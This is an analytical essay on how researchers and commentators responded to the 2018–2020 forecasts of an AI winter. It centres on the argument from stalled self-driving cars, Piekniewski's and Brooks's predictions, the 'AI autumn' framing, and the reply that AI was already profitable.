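# How AI researchers answered the 2018–2020 forecasts of an AI winter

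## The forecasts of an AI winter and the argument from self-driving cars

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it collapse. Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers and journalists forecast that a new one was near, and most of them started from the fact that self-driving cars were late. Elon Musk of Tesla had promised full autonomy by 2018, General Motors by 2019 and Ford by 2021. Those dates already looked doubtful by August 2018, when Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* directly linked the doubt to fears for the whole field. Writers of the time also used "winter" loosely to mean fading hype or stalled research, which made some of the later disputes harder to settle.

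The self-driving car industry did have a winter. In October 2022, *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) described a once red-hot sector that seemed to have lost its way. AI as a whole boomed, so the forecasters were wrong about AI but, for a while, fairly right about cars. This raises the questions of why the trouble with cars did not spread to the rest of AI, and whether anyone who said at the time that it would not spread had the right explanation.

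### Deep learning and the earlier winters

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Such a network uses simple arithmetic in each layer to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "ocelot". Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic (the parameters) until the network's answers on the examples are close to the right ones, without anyone specifying what an ocelot looks like. The approach is decades old, but Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, dates its popularity to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a network, now known as AlexNet, that did strikingly well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2018, web search, speech recognition and champion Go programs used deep learning, and self-driving cars used it for much of their vision.

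Histories of the field usually describe two earlier AI winters. In the first, from about 1974 to 1980, the British government and the US defence research agency DARPA cut their support after researchers had promised more than they delivered. The second began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers specialised for AI software, collapsed within a year. The boom in expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, ended soon after. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, disputes the first winter, arguing that the research community grew steadily throughout the 1970s.

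The 1987 collapse matters more here because it spread from one kind of product to the whole field. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel on the unease of older researchers, who worried that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. Two panellists warned of a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, followed by a severe cut in funding and then the end of serious research. Something close to that began three years after the panel, so anyone who thought in 2018 that self-driving cars might set off a similar slump had at least one precedent.

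### Piekniewski's post of May 2018

The best-known forecast appeared on a personal blog on 28 May 2018. In *AI winter is well on its way*, Filip Piekniewski (2018) conceded that the field still looked healthy, with more applicants than seats at its main research conference and plenty of corporate publicity about AI. But he saw signs of trouble, the most serious in autonomous driving. Data Science at Home's *Get ready for AI winter* (2018) introduced him as a computer-vision researcher at Koh Young Research America. VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) reprinted an edited version of the post, and in an October update, *AI winter*, Piekniewski (2018) reported nearly a quarter of a million views.

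Piekniewski first cited signs of a change in mood. Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and one of the most vocal champions of deep learning, had posted 0.802 tweets a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in the first months of 2018. Yann LeCun had moved at Facebook from head of research to chief AI scientist, which Piekniewski considered a step down. Other leading figures were visiting government officials in Canada and France, in his view to secure grants as corporate interest declined. He called these signs body language, but they are weak evidence even by that standard. Ng had posted only 0.320 tweets a day in 2015, hardly more than in 2018, and his tweeting peaked the following year.

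Piekniewski next disputed the slogan that deep learning scales almost without effort. He wrote that models with a thousand times as many parameters as AlexNet, which had about 60 million, probably existed by 2018, but he doubted that they were even a hundred times as capable. He also read a chart of computing use from the laboratory OpenAI as a sign of saturation. These points are separate from his argument about cars and support a forecast of a plateau, meaning a halt or marked slowing in the progress of the best systems, whatever happens to funding.

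The post, though, was mainly about self-driving cars. The chip maker Nvidia had promoted "end-to-end" driving, in which a network learns to turn camera images straight into driving actions. Piekniewski checked that promise against the reports that California requires from companies with a permit to test autonomous cars. The reports count disengagements, when the car's automated control ends and a human takes over. Nvidia's car had driven less than ten miles between disengagements. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver aid that he thought relied on the same kind of technology, could not yet stop at an intersection, recognise a traffic light or get round a roundabout. Musk's promised coast-to-coast drive had not taken place either. Musk explained that Tesla could have done it only with specialised code for one route, and he predicted that progress with neural networks would look small until it suddenly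 looked large. Piekniewski found that almost none of the big companies' figures followed that pattern.

Nvidia was a convenient choice. For the same twelve months, Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) gives 4.6 miles per disengagement for Nvidia, 1,214 for General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and 5,596 for Waymo, the former Google project. Critics noticed that Piekniewski had left out Waymo, and he answered them within days in *AI winter addendum* (2018). He objected that Waymo ran without safety drivers only in a quiet part of Phoenix, at no more than 25 miles an hour and under constant remote monitoring. He added that Google could pay for a million such cars at a loss without proving anything about autonomy. In October he cited press reports that Waymo's cars had trouble merging onto freeways and turning left. These are fair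 points about commercial readiness, but they are weaker evidence that the technology had stopped improving. Nvidia's 4.6 miles is no evidence of that, because a single year's figure cannot show a trend.

By his account, the heaviest blow came on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the *Preliminary Report* that the US National Transportation Safety Board published that May, the car's sensors registered the woman about six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact, and Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control.

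Piekniewski thought those seconds showed how the system differed from a human driver, who swerves first and names the obstacle afterwards. He argued that evolution has given people fast reflexes about space and movement, and that engineers do not train their systems to have such reflexes. End-to-end training skips the naming, but it gives the network little to learn from, because the camera delivers an enormous amount of information while the driving action is only a few numbers. The network therefore picks up accidental patterns. His remedy was to train a network to predict its entire perceptual input along with the action. This is closely related to self-supervised learning (learning by predicting parts of the data from other parts, with no human labels), on which the later language models depend.

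The finished investigation complicates his reading of the crash. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the agency put the probable cause on the safety driver, whose phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The full report, which the NTSB adopted in November 2019, also describes the rules that surrounded the perception system:

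- Whenever the software changed its label for an object, it dropped the record of that object's earlier movement, so each new guess about the woman's path started from nothing.
- It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.
- On detecting an emergency it held back the brakes for one second, because Uber worried about false alarms.

The system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which was a failure of perception, and Uber's worry about false alarms suggests that its engineers did not trust their detector. But much of the reason this failure led to a death was ordinary software design and poor supervision. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

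Piekniewski ended by comparing the prediction of an AI winter to the prediction of a stock market crash. Nobody can say when it will come, he wrote, but at some point it almost certainly will. He was partly describing a mechanism, which he spelled out in June. Investors talk the technology up while they look for buyers, so hype stays high until the buyers run out. The comparison also let him avoid giving a date, and without one his forecast could not be proved wrong. He admitted that he had no idea how deep the winter would be or what would follow it.

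### Marcus and Brooks

Brandom (2018), in *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*, published in The Verge on 3 July, reported that some experts were bracing for a painful correction in expectations. They included Gary Marcus of New York University, whose paper of January 2018 had listed ten concerns about deep learning. Marcus made the worry more precise by distinguishing interpolation from generalisation. A system interpolates when it has seen thousands of pictures of ocelots and decides whether a new picture belongs with them. To generalise, it would have to recognise an ocelot after seeing only house cats and jaguars, from the knowledge that ocelots lie somewhere between the two. Marcus argued that deep learning interpolates well but generalises badly.

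Marcus's forecast depended on whether driving is a matter of interpolation. If it is, more miles of data will solve the problem. Otherwise, the car meets each edge case (a rare situation that a system has seldom or never met in training) as if for the first time, and freak accidents will continue at much the same rate however many miles the fleet collects. Marcus compared driverless cars to an experiment whose answer nobody yet had, which made his forecast much more careful than Piekniewski's. He cited chatbots as a precedent, saying that companies had promised them in 2015 and then lost faith because conversation takes more than collected data. That example became much less convincing after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and chatbots became the best-known product of deep learning.

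Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had doubted the car makers' dates for years, is often grouped with those who forecast a winter. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he tended to agree with the Verge article, including what it said about the unsolved problems of AI. His best-known contribution, *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), is about the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level capabilities, and does not forecast a winter. Brooks reasoned that AGI could certainly drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project and now ran the start-up Aurora, expected driverless cars to spread over "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and he thought it was much further.

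The inference is valid if one grants the dates, but it applies only to tasks harder than driving. It has no bearing on translation, image search or any other system that does less than a person does. When a commenter collected other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, Brooks replied that the 30 to 50 years referred to cars that can drive anywhere on unmodified roads. He told another reader that deployment was slow because good performance in the average case does not bring good performance in edge cases. That explanation concerns the demands of driving, and someone who expected no winter could have given it too.

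### The argument in five premises

Piekniewski came closest to setting out the whole argument from self-driving cars in order, over two posts, and the other writers supplied parts of it. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Self-driving cars rest on deep learning.
2. Self-driving cars have stalled.
3. They have stalled because of limits of deep learning.
4. Those limits bind in other applications too.
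5. Funding for AI as a whole hangs on the cars.

So a winter for AI follows.

Premise 1, that the cars rest on deep learning, is only partly true, though hardly anyone disputed it. Brandom noted that many companies had turned to hand-coded rules for some of the car's behaviour, and the Uber car in Tempe followed a ready-made map and many written rules. Learned networks mattered most in perception, and their role in the car's decisions was less clear.

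Self-driving cars had "stalled" (premise 2) in the sense that the companies missed their dates, but the record indicates that the cars kept getting better. Waymo's rate in California rose only nine per cent between 2016 and 2017, from 5,128 miles per disengagement to 5,596, but Waymo (2019) reported 11,017 miles for 2018, nearly double the 2017 figure. Cruise went from 235 miles in 2016 to 1,254 in 2017, by the count in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows*. The numbers are only a rough measure of progress, though the sceptics themselves cited them. Companies choose which roads they test on, and The Robot Report points out that Waymo had moved much of its driving to Phoenix and no longer thought the California reports indicative of its whole programme, while Tesla had done no autonomous testing on the state's roads in 2017.

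It is harder to tell from statistics why the cars were late (premise 3). Waymo sorted its 63 disengagements of 2017 by cause. Sixteen were errors of perception and five were wrong predictions of what other road users would do. These 21, a third of the total, clearly involve the parts of the system where limits of learning would be expected to show. Hardware and software faults account for 22, and a reckless road user for one. The remaining 19 were "unwanted" manoeuvres, which may or may not reflect such limits. The difficulty of proving the cars safe could also explain the delay, even if deep learning had no relevant limits. Brandom cites a Rand Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to prove themselves as safe as human drivers.

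To support the claim that the same limits apply elsewhere (premise 4), Marcus cited chatbots and Piekniewski cited laboratory results. In his June addendum, Piekniewski listed studies in which image classifiers lost accuracy on newly collected test pictures, or in which altering a single pixel changed their answer. The brittleness was therefore not peculiar to cars, but the studies did not address whether it would ruin other products. Marcus was still arguing for the premise years later in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, where he expected the trouble with edge cases to return in automated doctors, all-purpose virtual assistants and home robots.

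Premise 5, that AI funding depends on self-driving cars, is Piekniewski's own and the least supported of the five. He called autonomous vehicles the focal point of investment in AI and predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in the field. He gave no figure for the cars' share of that investment. He argued instead that present earnings do not matter, because investors had put in enormous sums and compare what they get with what they expected.

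The argument can lead to an AI winter in two ways. The first is technical and depends on the first four premises: the cars have exposed limits that apply everywhere, so other products will also disappoint and investors will withdraw their money. The second is a panic, which requires only that the cars have stalled and that funding depends on them. Investors who lose money on cars may pull out of everything called "AI", even if the cars failed for reasons unrelated to deep learning. The collapse of the Lisp machine market, which cheaper general-purpose computers helped cause, is an example of the kind of event that could trigger such a panic.

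An answer that blocks one route to an AI winter can leave the other open. For example, showing that deep learning works very well outside cars does not show that frightened investors will notice. Denying that self-driving cars had stalled would block both routes, but it would explain nothing about how trouble in one field spreads to others, because it denies that there was any trouble. Researchers and industry figures challenged different parts of the argument.

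| Reply | What it denies | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| The coming season is an autumn: cooler expectations, continued funding, a harvest of useful applications | The last step, from the premises to a winter | Funding falls as sharply as expectations |
| AI already earns money | That funding hangs on the cars (5) | Investors leave in spite of the earnings |
| Slow deployment is not slow research | That limits of deep learning caused the stall (3) | Research results dry up as well |
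| Benchmark scores, the results on fixed tests that researchers use to compare systems, are still rising | That the limits bind elsewhere (4) | Scores flatten, or rise without any gain in use |
| The method improves with scale | That the limits are fixed, and so that they bind elsewhere (4) | Errors stop falling as computing power and data grow |
| The limits are real, and new methods will overcome them | The last step: a limit of deep learning need not be a limit of AI | No better method arrives before the money goes |

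This assignment of replies to premises is a little rough. People who replied in a blog post or an interview did not specify which premise they were answering, and they often used "slow deployment" to answer both the second and the third.

### What makes a reason the right one

Anyone who predicted in 2018 that there would be no AI winter turned out to be right. That alone earns little credit, because with only two possible answers, a guess could easily be right. A forecast was right for the right reason if it named, before the outcome was known, a cause that did keep the problems with self-driving cars from spreading to the rest of AI. Four tests can be used to identify such a reason.

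1. Somebody stated it before the outcome was known.
2. It names a cause.
3. It would have been false had the stall spread.
4. Later evidence shows that cause at work.

The test of timing is harder to pass than it looks for replies from 2018 to 2020. People often interpret a vague remark from 2018 using what everybody learned by 2023, and this test doesn't allow that. Replies that offer only confidence or a track record fail the second test because they don't give a cause. More replies will fail the third test. Many true statements about AI in 2018, such as that it attracted gifted people, would have stayed true through a collapse, so they cannot explain why there was none.

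The last test is whether there is evidence about the mechanism itself, beyond the fact that AI flourished. If the proposed cause is that driving has demands of its own, driving should stay hard even while AI advances quickly elsewhere, and there are signs of that. In August 2026 Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that Waymo had published an argument that AI offers no quick way to safe autonomy. Waymo's argument counts as evidence, but it deserves less weight because Waymo has a stake in the question. As Axios points out, the safety standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of road data.

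Two invented replies to Piekniewski, dated June 2018, show how the tests distinguish between people who reach the same conclusion. Two researchers, Anna and Ben, both write that there will be no winter. Anna argues that a car has to handle nearly every rare event before anyone can sell it without a driver, whereas a translation program that garbles one sentence in fifty is already useful, and that investors will keep funding products that are useful despite their mistakes. Ben argues that sceptics were also wrong when they said a computer would never beat a Go champion.

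Anna names a cause, the difference in how much harm an error does. Her claim would have been refuted if translation, search and speech recognition had stalled and lost their funding along with the cars, because she said those products could live with mistakes. A later reader could also test it by checking whether error-tolerant products kept getting funded while rare events still held up the cars. Ben's remark about Go is true, but it would have been just as true in the middle of a winter. He might even have the better record as a forecaster. If he had added that 2023 would be the biggest year AI had ever seen, he would have been right, but readers in 2018 would have had no reason to believe him.

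## Winter, autumn and plateau as rival descriptions

People who argued about an AI winter in 2018–2020 often meant different things by it. In March 2020 AIhub (2020), a website about AI, published a conversation among seven academics on whether the field could avoid another winter. Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt noted that the phrase could mean a cooling of overheated expectations, a fall in funding or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University replied that it usually means funding drying up "in all directions". He regarded a fall in government money as the serious warning sign.

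Each of the three can happen alone, but they happened at about the same time in the late 1980s, which is probably why people treat them as one thing.

Expectations for AI cooled between 2016 and 2021, but spending and research continued. *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021), published in Fortune, recalls hopes of robot pizza cooks, cures for rare diseases and self-driving commutes. By September 2021, a high-profile pizza-robot start-up had switched to food packaging, and companies were testing self-driving cars in only a few cities. Businesses still kept paying for AI, and language and vision systems kept improving.

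AI research continued in Britain in the 1970s even though funding fell. Bewley recalls in *Forget Summer and Winter. AI progress is more like a boat trip* that the Lighthill report, a harsh review of the field, led to drastic cuts. In the same period, researchers produced influential theories of perception and knowledge representation, and first showed that expert systems could help with real medical and business decisions. Haigh similarly found that the research community grew throughout the decade.

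Progress can also slow while funding grows. François Chollet, who wrote the popular deep learning software Keras, tweeted in 2018 that roughly a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress was the slowest he had seen in five years. Piekniewski quoted the tweet as a sign of changing sentiment. If Chollet was right, he was describing a plateau during a boom. But he may not have been right, because progress varied by area. *Biggest AI Stories of 2019*, an annual review, reported both stalled driverless cars and a major advance in language processing.

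A reply to a winter forecast can therefore refute it in one sense of "winter" but not in the others. The main research conference sold out within minutes in 2018, which showed strong interest in AI but was no evidence that the research was going well. Piekniewski could accept that fact and still hold to his forecast. A record score on a test is evidence of progress, but it is weak evidence of whether investors will stay patient.

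Sceptics used the word "winter" just as loosely. In December 2019, DigiChina's *Could an ‘AI Winter’ Be on the Horizon for China?* reported that some leading investors expected a winter in Chinese AI, while others saw a booming industry. One anonymous investor complained that good data was scarce, that training data did not match real operating conditions, and that companies selling to other businesses could not keep their AI staff. These are real problems, but an industry can have all of them while its funding grows.

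### The idea of an AI autumn

In April 2019 Jeffrey Bigham, who directs a programme in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted an AI autumn rather than a winter in a blog post that The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019) quotes at length. Bigham agreed with the sceptics that the hype was deflating, but he expected it to leave behind "a rich harvest of human-centered technical work" because powerful machine learning increasingly came in easy-to-use software libraries. He expected building models to matter less than finding problems "both important enough to matter" and "narrow enough" for a particular method to solve.

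Bigham was denying premise 4 for some problems, since whatever held back the cars need not hold back a well-chosen narrow application. The quoted passages contain little about premise 5, that frightened investors would leave regardless. The Next Web raised that possibility itself, adding that thousands of start-ups could go under in a panic if Bigham was wrong. Bigham also had an interest in the forecast, since he recommended his own department's curriculum as the way to prepare for the harvest.

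Piekniewski, the best-known forecaster of winter, was making much the same bet. He worked at Accel Robotics, a company developing shops without cashiers. In *AI update, late 2019* (Piekniewski, 2019), published that November, he described his current project as doable with existing technology, unlike the "moonshots". He gave the reason in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (Piekniewski, 2021): such a product does not carry the liability problems of driving and has a completely different balance of risk and reward. That is close to what the invented Anna argued about translation. Piekniewski accepted that a technology too unreliable for the road could still be good enough for a shop, which weakens the inference from self-driving cars to other uses of AI.

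The BBC's *Researchers*, a January 2020 article on whether a winter was near, brought the term "AI autumn" to a larger audience. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield University, told the BBC that he liked the term, and according to the article, several others agreed. The article's reason for avoiding the word "winter" is that billions were going into AI and more breakthroughs were likely. The investment is weak evidence against a winter, because investment is always high just before it collapses.

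The other researchers whom the BBC quoted agreed with one another less than a shared label would suggest:

- Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research had a sense that AI was "transitioning to a new phase", which is compatible with almost anything.
- Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, spoke of "a general feeling of plateau".
- Neil Lawrence, who had recently left Amazon for Cambridge, thought the industry was still in its "wonder years".
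- Koray Kavukcuoglu, vice president of research at DeepMind, expected renewed efforts in the 2020s to build systems that could handle a wide range of tasks. His company's view was that researchers were "only just scratching the surface".

Rieser and Kavukcuoglu gave opposite impressions of how research was going. Lawrence's phrase suggests a field still near its beginning, which is closer to Kavukcuoglu's view. None of the four predicted a loss of funding. The people quoted in the article agreed most clearly about expectations. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that companies with an interest in overhyping AI had done so, and Catherine Breslin, formerly of Amazon, hoped for a more measured view in the next decade. Marcus wanted "real innovation", and Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called for methods that learn from less data.

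Kavukcuoglu's expectation also fits badly with Bigham's autumn, because Bigham thought the gains would come from choosing narrow problems, while DeepMind was still aiming at general-purpose AI. Anyone who called both of these "autumn" meant only "not winter".

A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot responded to the article with a more definite reason. AI had crashed hard after its 1980s boom, the commenter wrote, but would not do so again because too many people now used it in the real world. Whether this causal claim is true does not depend on what the period is called.

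Bewley, a doctoral student at the University of Bristol, wanted to drop the seasonal metaphor. He compared AI research to a boat trip in fog. In a narrow channel the banks rush past and the direction is obvious, but on a wide stretch the crew has no landmarks and cannot tell how fast the boat is moving, though the current may be just as strong. This comparison distinguishes progress in research from excitement about it better than the seasons do. But if nobody can really know the rate of progress, as Bewley held, a plateau is almost impossible to detect. His most definite expectation, that deep learning's dominance was probably ending, was wrong.

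### How the autumn forecast fared

The autumn forecast combines three claims: expectations will cool, funding will hold, and the gains will come from narrow applications.

Expectations cooled for a few years. Brooks (2021) found that some of his 2018 predictions, which had struck people as pessimistic, now looked like "of course". But the cooling mostly affected grand hopes such as self-driving cars and human-level AI. Russ Altman, a bioengineer and computer scientist at Stanford, told Vanian that the chief executives of biomedical companies were pressing their technology officers for an AI strategy more than they had five years before. Then ChatGPT arrived, and in 2023 the hype went into "hyperdrive", according to IFLScience's *The AI winter is coming in 2024, a top scientist predicts*. Samim Winiger, a former Google researcher, had told the BBC that people would come to discuss the different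 things called "AI" separately and see them as just another form of computation, but so far the opposite has happened.

The claim about funding held up better. In the AIhub conversation, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, said he was "a little less worried" about a winter than before. Eighteen months later he told Vanian that the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter". The worry returned in 2022, the year of the slump in self-driving. In *Digesting 2022*, Loukides (2023) recalls that the year began with talk of an AI winter and that anxiety about funding lasted throughout. He still thought it had been a fantastic year for AI and singled out ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November.

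The autumn forecasters were right about funding, but most of them had not foreseen ChatGPT. If existing products would have sustained funding through 2023 without it, the forecasters understood the situation well. Otherwise, they were right because of a product they had mostly not expected. I see no way to settle this from the course of events alone, since it depends on how solid the earnings from older applications were.

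The claim about narrow applications failed most clearly, and the technique that proved it wrong already existed when Bigham wrote. *Biggest AI Stories of 2019* describes how researchers had begun to train a language model on a huge collection of unlabelled text until it was generally proficient, then adjust it to each task with a smaller, specialised collection. Developers using this method no longer have to start from a narrow problem. The commercial uses that Vanian listed in 2021 were still fairly narrow, such as translation and helping call-centre workers identify a customer's problem. ChatGPT then gave the public one program for essays, computer code, travel plans and much else.

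Bigham was wrong about the narrowness of the problems but at least partly right about the value of fitting the technology to its users. Loukides points out that GPT-3, the language model behind ChatGPT, was not new, and that ChatGPT made it usable in ways people had not imagined. Giving ordinary people a better way to use an existing model is a success for human-computer interaction, which is Bigham's subject.

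### Piekniewski's winter without a date

The autumn forecast was specific enough to be partly wrong, but it is less clear what would have counted as evidence against Piekniewski's forecast of a winter. In his June 2018 reply to critics, he called hype "a lagging indicator" and said the lag was often considerable. He wrote that the winter would become official only long after seed financing, the earliest money that start-ups receive, had dried up. On this view, full conferences and confident press releases were not evidence against him.

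The defence is partly reasonable, since markets often look healthy just before a crash. It is also testable, because if seed financing dries up first, several years of healthy seed investment in AI would have shown that no winter was under way. Piekniewski's updates focused instead on individual companies in trouble, such as the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, which Apple took over, reportedly days before its cash ran out. Hanson explained in the AIhub conversation that such cases are weak evidence because AI was going in so many directions that some ventures would fail by chance. But he thought such failures could damage the reputation of the rest, which is how a panic might begin.

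Piekniewski's October 2018 update included a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. He wrote that, when he last checked, AI had still not solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game that had been notoriously hard for learning programs. On 1 November he added a correction because OpenAI had beaten it, and in January he added another, crediting a laboratory at Uber as well. He corrected himself promptly and in public, as a good forecaster should. But on the winter itself he wrote only that the next six months would be interesting and that the bubble would take a while to deflate, which was too vague for any event to force a correction.

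In May 2019, Piekniewski (2019) wrote in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* that the AI bubble was bursting, and that the people with most to lose were therefore making the most outrageous claims they could think of. This reasoning made bad news from a company evidence that the bubble was bursting, and good news evidence that insiders were trying to keep it inflated. Either inference may be right in a particular case, but together they mean that almost no industry announcement could have counted against his forecast.

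He did make one forecast with dates. In November 2019 he correctly predicted that there would be no fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none through at least 2023. He also wrote that without a scientific breakthrough, self-driving cars would probably remain a pipe dream for decades, apart from slow services in places like a university campus. That now looks wrong, because by 2025 Waymo was running driverless taxis in five major US cities, though with remote staff to help the cars.

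In April 2020 the pandemic became another possible cause of a winter. Piekniewski (2020), in *DeflAition*, expected the economic downturn to have a huge impact on AI. If funding had collapsed that year, many readers would have credited him with a correct forecast. But sceptics' forecasts should also be judged by whether they are right for the right reason, and the collapse would have had nothing to do with the limits of deep learning.

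He came closest to admitting an error a year later, in May 2021, when he wrote that the end of the self-driving dream had taken longer than he anticipated to finish off the deep learning boom, but that he was still "pretty convinced" it would. He also wrote that the hype was deflating "pretty strongly" and that even the biggest enthusiasts admitted things were less rosy than they had hoped. He had kept his forecast but changed his account of how it would come true. In June 2018 he had insisted that people do not slowly come to admit such mistakes and that the end comes in sudden attacks of panic.

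In *Ai Reflections*, his first long assessment after ChatGPT, Piekniewski (2023) estimated that the AI boom had cost at least 100 billion dollars and argued that it had been "nothing but a failure" in critical real-world applications. He wondered whether people in a hundred years would see it as a second industrial revolution or a massive waste of capital, and concluded that time would tell. Whether investors spend their money well is a fair question, but it is different from his 2018 prediction that they would stop spending it.

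In his 2023 post, Piekniewski conceded that language models showed "just how powerful that paradigm can be", meaning training a network to predict what comes next, which he had recommended for vision in 2018. He still doubted that language was the right thing to predict, since he considered it a distant shadow of the physical world. He saw AI's most successful applications in visual effects, and he noted that this work tolerates occasional errors because people can fix them, which gave him another reason why AI could succeed in one industry while failing at driving.

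In a later post, *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski calculated that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's timetable for machine intelligence was at least 23 years behind. He could do this because Kurzweil's chart included years. The AI winter forecast in 2018 had no such dates, so nobody can make the same calculation for it.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. As Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, explains, "NET" before a year means that something will happen no earlier than that year and "BY" means that it will have happened by then. Some predictions carry both, which creates a window. The entries that bear most directly on a winter or a plateau, as they appear in Brooks (2026),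 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, are these:

| Prediction | Date | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Academics begin to grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Expectations |
| The technical press starts reporting those limits | BY 2018 | Expectations |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Expectations |
| Venture capitalists realise that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off | NET 2021 | What funders look for |
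| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Progress |

None of these is a forecast that funding will fall. Several are also easier to satisfy than they look. The first date had already passed when Brooks published the list. The third prediction is about what newspapers would print, so it could come true even though deep learning was about to have its greatest success. The fourth can fail only if investors reach the view too early, so Brooks is right even if they never reach it.

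The last entry is the most interesting because it sets a time window and concerns the technology itself. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asks whether he saw large language models coming and answers "No and yes". He did not know what the next big thing would be, but he expected one no earlier than 2023 and thought someone had already written the key paper. Language models became generally accepted as the next big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year.

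I think Brooks is too generous to himself. He originally predicted a next big thing "beyond deep learning", and large language models are deep learning. The January 2026 summary leaves that phrase out. He deserves credit for expecting something big in those years when others expected a long winter, but he seems to have expected something else to replace deep learning, which has not yet happened.

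Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis raises a similar problem. In 2018 he predicted that no such service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. Waymo's service looks like that to most passengers. Around the start of 2025, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something appears to have arrived early but differs from what companies had promised. He puts Waymo in it because people still step in to help its cars. He has some evidence that this matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions because they were sending requests for human confirmation faster than staff could answer them.

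The distinction is real, but Brooks introduced it only after the cars were on the road, which is convenient for him. In 2026, however, he made one of his predictions easier to refute by deciding that taxis with remote human help would count as driverless. He had predicted that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would have driverless taxis before 2028, and he still expects this to hold.

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up pretty well overall and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He left the original wording and dates in place so readers can disagree with his marking, which is the main advantage of his method over Piekniewski's. He also recalls that at the end of 2017, when Bitcoin was trading at up to 14,377 dollars, he nearly predicted a date for its fall to 200. He decided against it because the current price made no sense to him, so he had no reason to think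 a future price would. The same caution applies to inferring from an irrational boom that a crash must be near.

### Putting a number on winter

A forecast of an AI winter needs to define "winter" as well as give a date. The IFLScience headline gave 2024 as the date of a winter, and by the usual standard of funding, it did not come. But someone who defined a winter as cooler expectations could always cite a disappointed user or investor as evidence that it had.

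In March 2023, Erich Grunewald's *The Prospect of an AI Winter* defined a winter more strictly, as a fall of at least 50 per cent in annual global investment in AI. He was responding to a new winter forecast by William Eden, who argued that AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand, that they would not get much better, and that they might not make much money. Grunewald (2023) put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 per cent. Because he gave a probability, a winter by then would not strictly prove him wrong, but it would count heavily against his judgement.

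By this definition, a slump in self-driving cars counts as an AI winter only if it drags down enough other investment to halve the total. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a fall of 40 per cent would ruin many companies but would not qualify. Still, if Piekniewski had written in 2018 that global investment in AI would halve by the end of 2021, readers could have checked the forecast against the figures without arguing about hype.

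The number doesn't show why investment fell, though. A severe recession might halve investment in AI along with everything else, and that would be a winter by Grunewald's definition even if every AI product on the market worked well and made money.

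## The reply that AI was already useful and profitable

The most common reply to the forecasts was that AI already worked and already made money. Martin Ford asked Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng about a possible winter in interviews for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Hinton, who co-created AlexNet, said that people had expected great things of AI in the past and had not got them, but that "today, it's already done great things, so it can't possibly all be just hype." His examples were speech recognition on cell phones, object recognition in photos, and Google's machine translation. He allowed that an advertisement he had seen for a 19.9-trillion-dollar industry might be hype, but said that a multi-billion-dollar industry was not, because several companies had put billions into the technology and it had worked for them.

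Ng thought the earlier winters came because the technologies were not very useful and created far less value than people expected. This time, he said, many more people were working on deep learning, and many more projects and companies were using it, than six months before, so revenue was growing strongly. Large companies were backing the technology because of results they could already see. But he wanted people to lower their expectations of AGI, which he thought the success of deep learning had wrongly inflated.

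Michael Littman made a more modest claim in AIhub's *Can we avoid another “AI winter”?* (2020). He thought the large-scale use of AI protected against "the worst possible outcomes" of a winter, which leaves room for a milder one. Ford later took a similar view in an IEEE Spectrum extract from his next book, writing that another winter, if one came, was likely to be mild.

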